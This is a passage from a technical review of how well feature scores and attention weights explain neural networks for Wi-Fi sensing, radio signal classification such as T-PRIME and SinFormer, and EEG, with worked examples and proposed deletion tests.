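Covert and colleagues tested how well the scores predict how useful a set of inputs is. They retrained models on thousands of random subsets and compared each model's performance with the sum of its inputs' scores. The correlation was 0.99 for bank data with 16 features but only 0.49 for digit images with 784 pixels. CSI is more like the images because many of its neighbouring values are similar. Guarino and colleagues don't report a test that removes the highest-scoring antennas or subcarriers.

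### Is amplitude the shortcut?

In the combined network trained on everyone's data, the amplitudes at antennas 1 and 2 scored highest, while the phase differences scored close to zero. Guarino and colleagues call amplitude a "leaky shortcut" that depends on the person and the room, and suggest that phase differences might generalise better.

Their accuracy figures only partly support this. Networks that used amplitude did best with new people. Networks that used phase differences did slightly better in new rooms and at new receiver positions, but their accuracy in the unseen office was at most 28%. If amplitude were the main obstacle, a network without it should have done much better. The Doppler-based network that Cominelli and colleagues tested also did little better than guessing in new rooms, although its designers had tried to remove the effects of the surroundings.

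Amplitude can also transfer to new rooms to some extent. Jiang and colleagues first trained a network to fill in missing parts of amplitude recordings from many datasets, then trained it to recognise gestures. Its accuracy in a new room was 41.2%, compared with 33.5% without the first step. Both figures are far below the 91.5% it reached under familiar conditions.

The near-zero scores for phase differences are also hard to reconcile with the empty-room results. When person 2 was left out of training, adding phase differences to amplitude made the network recognise the empty room almost perfectly. Phase differences may matter mainly for this one class, which an average over all activities would hide, or the improvement may be due to chance in training. Swapping only the phase differences between empty-room recordings and others would show whether the network trained on both inputs uses them.

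Gain control, rather than movement, could explain the high scores for amplitude. It changes the amplitude on all subcarriers together and cancels out of phase differences, so a network that used it would give high importance to amplitude, spread broadly over the subcarriers, and almost none to phase. The recordings come from ASUS routers, and Portner and colleagues found large jumps in gain in the two ASUS routers they tested, which were a different model. Guarino and colleagues normalise each antenna by its mean amplitude, but if they compute one mean per recording, jumps within the recording remain in the data. Dividing every packet by its own average amplitude, retraining the network and repeating the SAGE analysis would show how much of amplitude's importance comes from the receiver.

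## Attention in transformers that read radio signals

A transformer computes a table of attention weights for every signal it processes. Each row adds up to 1 and shows how much each piece of the signal contributes to the new representation of one piece. Radio researchers have built transformers that identify Wi-Fi standards, recognise transmitters and process channel measurements, mostly because attention improves accuracy. Radio studies offer very little evidence on whether the weights also explain the predictions, although the table looks like an explanation.

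### Cutting a signal into tokens

*T-PRIME* (Belgiovine, Groen and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that distinguishes the Wi-Fi standards 802.11b, g, n and ax. The larger version takes 8,192 I/Q samples, or about 0.41 milliseconds of signal, and cuts them into 64 slices of 128 samples. It interleaves the $I$ and $Q$ values of each slice into a vector of 256 real numbers, which becomes one token.

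A channel matrix can be split into tokens in much the same way. If a base station has 32 antennas and measures 32 subcarriers, the channel is a grid of 1,024 complex numbers. Dividing the grid into 4-by-4 squares gives 64 tokens.

Learned matrices turn each token $x_i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i$. The attention weight $w_{ij}$ is the exponential of the score $s_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores for query $q_i$. With 64 tokens, the weights form a 64 × 64 table with 4,096 entries, and a transformer usually computes several such tables in every layer.

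### What a phase rotation does to the weights

A complex-valued transformer can use the real part of the complex inner product as its score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Re}(q_i^H k_j)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The superscript $H$ means the query is transposed and conjugated. For example, suppose three tokens hold one sample each, $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = j$ and $z_3 = -1$, and each token's query is twice its sample and its key equals its sample. The scores for token 1 are then 2, 0 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, so the attention weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

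Rotating the whole signal by an angle $\theta$ leaves these weights unchanged, because the conjugate cancels the rotation:

$$(W_Q e^{j\theta} z_i)^H (W_K e^{j\theta} z_j) = e^{-j\theta}e^{j\theta}\,(W_Q z_i)^H (W_K z_j) = q_i^H k_j.$$

This requires both maps to be complex linear and free of bias terms. A constant added to the query or key doesn't rotate with the signal, and neither does a position code added to each token. Without the conjugate, a factor of $e^{j2\theta}$ would remain.

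A network that treats $I$ and $Q$ as two real channels has no such guarantee. Suppose it has learned to use only $I$, with queries of $2I$ and keys of $I$. For the three samples above, it computes the same weights as the complex network. After a rotation of 90°, the $I$ values are 0, −1 and 0. The query of token 1 is then zero, so all its scores are zero and each weight is 1/3. The largest weight has fallen from 0.867 to 0.333, although the message is the same. T-PRIME also treats $I$ and $Q$ as real channels. Training on randomly simulated channels may have made it fairly tolerant of rotation, but its structure does not enforce this.

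The complex version cancels only a constant rotation. A frequency offset of 1,000 Hz rotates the phase by 2.3° from one T-PRIME slice to the next, and by 145° from the first slice to the last. Scores based on the magnitude of the inner product would remove most of this effect, but would also discard the phase relation between slices.

### Do the weights explain a prediction?

*Comparative Analysis of Attention Mechanisms for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) describes attention weights as "the relevance of position j when processing position i". Researchers working on text have disputed this natural reading since 2019.

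Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with an attention layer. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. In many cases, Jain and Wallace could also shuffle the weights or construct very different ones with almost no change in the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed a trained network's attention weights separately for each text, whereas training adjusts attention together with the rest of the network. They trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, which worked better on some datasets than on others. They then tested both sets of weights, held fixed, in a simpler network that read each word without its context. The original weights led to better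 predictions than the altered ones, so they did contain information about which words matter. They argued that a second set of weights doesn't disqualify the first, because a prediction can have more than one reasonable explanation.

Both sides have a point, and the objection by Jain and Wallace matters more for radio signals. An attention layer outputs $\sum_j w_{ij}v_j$, so if two tokens have the same value vector, weight can move from one to the other without changing the output. A network trained only to identify the standard probably computes nearly the same value vector for many slices of a Wi-Fi payload.

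The modulation classifier in *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) shows what else the weights leave out. After its transformer layers, it summarises the signal by a weighted sum over time steps, with attention weights $\beta_t$ and representations $F_t$, and feeds the sum to a linear classifier. If $u_c$ contains the classifier's weights for modulation $c$, the score is, apart from a constant,

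$$u_c \cdot \sum_t \beta_t F_t = \sum_t \beta_t\,(u_c\cdot F_t).$$

The contribution of a time step is therefore $\beta_t(u_c\cdot F_t)$. A step with a weight of 0.8 and $u_c\cdot F_t = 0.1$ contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and $u_c\cdot F_t = 3$ contributes 0.6. The network uses the same weights to score every modulation, so the weights alone can't explain why it chose QPSK over 8PSK. Each $F_t$ also contains information from other time steps, so even the full product can't be attributed to the samples at time $t$ alone.

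Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to account for this mixing by multiplying the tables of successive layers. Most transformers add a layer's input to its attention output, as the modulation classifier in *RIS-MAE* (2025) does, so a token also keeps part of its own representation. Rollout imitates this by averaging each table $A$ with the identity matrix:

$$R = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_2\,\tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_l = \tfrac12(A_l + \mathbb{1}).$$

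Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to represent the residual connections, and then multiplies the results across layers. Suppose the first of two layers has the attention rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and token 1 gives token 2 a weight of 0.8 in the second layer. Rollout then gives token 2 a share of only 0.38 for token 1. The method does not account for the value vectors, the network's non-attention layers or the predicted class.

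AttnLRP (2024) instead passes the class score backwards through the network using layer-wise relevance propagation, the method X-REFINE applies to channel estimators. It adds rules for the operations inside attention. For instance, when an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half of the product's relevance, and the weight's half continues back to the query and the key. This gives every input number a signed score. Like other attributions, these scores still need to be tested for faithfulness.

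### Attention or a longer input in T-PRIME

Belgiovine and colleagues state that T-PRIME learns how Wi-Fi frames are built through its attention mechanism, using patterns beyond the preamble. Their main comparison measures accuracy on simulated signals. At an SNR of −10 dB, the large version reached 98%, more than 60% better than any of the four other networks. Those networks also received much less of the signal:

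| Network | I/Q samples per input | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| T-PRIME, large | 8,192 | 6.8 million |
| T-PRIME, small | 1,536 | 1.6 million |
| ResNet | 1,024 | 162,000 |
| Convolutional network | 512 | 4.1 million |
| AMCNet | 128 | 462,000 |
| MCformer | 128 | 78,000 |

AMCNet and MCformer also use attention, so attention alone can't explain the gap. A longer input helps at low SNR because the network can average over more noise. It is also much more likely to contain a preamble. The simulated 802.11g bursts contain at least four packets in 32,960 samples, so if the packets are evenly spaced, nearly every input to the large T-PRIME contains the start of a packet, while a 512-sample input seldom does. After a wider search for training settings, all the networks improved and AMCNet overtook the small T-PRIME at low SNR, although the large version stayed ahead.

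T-PRIME also has no position codes, because they didn't affect accuracy, so its attention layers have no information about the order of the slices. Swapping two slices only swaps the corresponding rows and columns of the attention table. The final layers may still depend on order, but the attention weights can represent that a header follows a preamble only through the contents of the slices. Shuffling the 64 slices and measuring accuracy again would show how much their order matters. If accuracy barely fell, "frame structure" would be a misleading name for what the network had learned.

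### Why T-PRIME classified noise as class 0

Trudeau and Chowdhury examined T-PRIME's embeddings, the outputs of the layer just before classification, rather than its attention. The model classified noise as class 0 at every power level. They suggest this happened because class 0 is 802.11g "with 1024 OFDM subcarriers", and a signal with that many subcarriers resembles noise when the receiver isn't synchronised.

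The details of this explanation don't fit. An 802.11g channel has 64 subcarriers. An 802.11ax channel has 256 at 20 MHz, the width used here, and 1,024 only at 80 MHz. The project's code page, *T-PRIME Repository*, puts 802.11ax first and 802.11g fourth in its default class lists, so class 0 was probably 802.11ax unless AURA used its own class order.

The number of subcarriers is also a weak reason for the confusion. A sum of $N$ independent 16QAM subcarriers approaches Gaussian noise as $N$ grows, and one measure of how close it comes is

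$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|x|^4}{(\mathbb{E}|x|^2)^2} = 2 - \frac{0.68}{N}.$$

The value is 2 for noise, 1.987 for 802.11g with its 52 active subcarriers, and 1.997 for 802.11ax with its 242. Over 8,192 samples, the measured value varies by about 0.02 by chance, so the amplitudes of either standard are practically indistinguishable from noise.

Bandwidth may be a better explanation. White noise fills the whole 20 MHz, 802.11ax about 18.9 MHz and 802.11g only about 16.6 MHz, so of the four standards, 802.11ax has the spectrum most like noise. Filtering the noise to 16.6 MHz before giving it to T-PRIME would test this. If the prediction switched to 802.11g, the network would be using the width of the spectrum.

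Preprocessing may explain why the answer doesn't change with power. T-PRIME's receiver scales every signal to the same power, so if AURA kept this step, weak and strong noise reached the network at equal strength. This scaling raised accuracy from 52.5% to 92.8% for signals sent at the lowest of four power levels. The live receiver built by Belgiovine and colleagues has a fifth class for noise, like the repaired ORACLE network, and was correct 96.7% of the time in two rooms not used in training.

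Trudeau and Chowdhury also plotted the embeddings as they lowered the SNR. At 0 dB, the clusters for the four standards had moved but largely kept their shapes, which they think suggests that training on noisier data could help. The distance a cluster moves in these plots means little, because they used t-SNE, which mainly preserves which points are neighbours. Their reference accuracies for T-PRIME are 25%, 60% and 90%, presumably at −20, 0 and 20 dB. These figures don't match the near-perfect accuracy that Belgiovine and colleagues report at 0 dB in simulation, so the two groups may have tested different versions or data.

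### Attention at several scales in SinFormer

Yang, Li and Ren (2026) designed the attention in *SinFormer* around the flaws that identify a transmitter. They argue that a frequency offset affects the whole signal, whereas an amplifier distorts only the high-amplitude stretches. SinFormer cuts a recording of 2,000 real-valued samples into 20 patches and computes attention in sixteen parallel modules. Some modules compare single patches, and others group the keys and values of two, five or ten patches.

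The argument is physically reasonable, because a frequency offset is far easier to measure over a long stretch of signal. At the recordings' carrier frequency of 2,230 MHz, an offset of one part in a million turns the phase by 8° over a whole 10-microsecond recording but by only 0.4° within a patch.

Yang and colleagues trained the network on eight radios in seven indoor sessions and tested it on new recordings from those sessions and on two outdoor ones. The table compares versions with and without the grouped attention and an auxiliary task, in which the network also reconstructs its input during training:

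| Version | Familiar sessions | Outdoor 1 | Outdoor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.7% | 52.8% | 71.0% |
| Grouped attention | 99.6% | 53.3% | 74.8% |
| Auxiliary task | 99.8% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Both | 99.4% | 57.1% | 82.4% |

Grouped attention makes no real difference under familiar conditions, but it helps in the second outdoor session, especially together with the auxiliary task. This suggests the design is useful, but it doesn't show that the coarse modules measure frequency offset or that the fine ones detect amplifier distortion. Yang and colleagues don't show or test the attention weights. One could test the modules' roles by adding a known frequency offset to the recordings, disabling the modules one scale at a time, and seeing which scale the changes in the predictions depend on.

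Anyone plotting the attention weights would have to allow for the signal format. The samples come from a wave centred on 77 MHz, and each patch lasts half a microsecond, so it spans 38.5 cycles. A leaked carrier at the centre frequency, one of the flaws that can identify a transmitter, therefore changes sign from one patch to the next. This alone could make an attention map alternate between odd and even patches.

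### Foundation models and channel matrices

Wireless foundation models are large networks that learn from mixed radio data, often by filling in hidden parts, before engineers adapt them to particular tasks. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks*, Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues (2026) report that transformers have become the dominant design, and they include the Large Wireless Model among recent examples. They credit these models with better transfer between tasks and less need for labelled data, but list interpretability as an open problem. Good results on many tasks show that a model's representations are useful, but not which parts of a channel they depend on.

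With channel matrices, attention maps have a problem of their own. In the 32 by 32 example, a single path with angle $\varphi$ and delay $\tau$ contributes

$$H_{m,k} = a\,e^{-j\pi m\sin\varphi}\,e^{-j2\pi k\Delta f\tau}$$

at antenna $m$ and subcarrier $k$, where $\Delta f$ is the subcarrier spacing. Its strength is $|a|$ everywhere, and every 4 by 4 patch equals the first one times a phase factor. If the scores used the magnitude of the complex inner product, without position codes, all the weights would be exactly 1/64. If they used the real part, the weights would vary from patch to patch, but only because of phase. In neither case does a bright patch mark the location of a wall or a person. A Fourier transform over antennas and subcarriers concentrates each path near one angle and one delay, so tokens cut from the transformed matrix would be easier to interpret.

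### Deletion tests and evidence from brain signals

Studies that delete the most attended parts of a radio signal and measure the effect are hard to find. MatryMask removed high-scoring inputs from a transformer for Wi-Fi sensing, but the scores came from learned masks, not from attention. Research on electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, has gone further. Like CSI, EEG consists of many correlated channels over time, and people can't judge an explanation of either at a glance.

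*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP, gradient times input, Grad-CAM and raw attention to EEG transformers. It judged the maps mostly by appearance and by agreement between methods, and found AttnLRP clearer than Grad-CAM. But AttnLRP failed on two models. In one, the token values were only about 0.01, and AttnLRP divides by these values, so the relevance grew roughly a hundredfold in each of twelve blocks. In the same model, attention in the middle blocks matched the expected brain regions better than attention in the last ones, so plotting only the final layer would have given a different impression.

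Such checks are stricter when the correct answer is known beforehand. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, 2026) trained an EEG transformer to detect heartbeats, which are most visible at the electrode nearest the heart, and AttnLRP assigned nearly all the relevance to that electrode. They then trained networks to distinguish left from right fist movements. Those that failed on new people relied heavily on electrodes near the eyes, probably because the volunteers looked towards a marker on the left or right of the screen. A radio test with a known answer could use two classes of packets that are identical except for one altered slice, and check whether attention or AttnLRP highlights that slice.

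*EEG-Xplain* (2026) describes a full deletion test for EEG models. Results from Širca and colleagues suggest that the way the top-ranked features are removed needs care. When they set the electrodes over the brain region relevant to each task to zero, one model's accuracy fell by an average of 12.0 percentage points. When they left the same electrodes out of the input, it fell by only 3.8 points, so most of the region's apparent importance came from the effect of the zeros on the model.

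Some radio transformers are trained on signals with hidden patches. In its first training stage, SinFormer learns to reconstruct signals after random patches are replaced with a placeholder token, and RIS-MAE also hides patches during training. An analyst could replace the most attended patches with the same placeholder, since the network has already encountered it, although later training on complete signals may have made the network handle it less well. The test should also replace equal numbers of random patches and of the highest-power patches, because attention that merely follows signal strength would otherwise look like an explanation.
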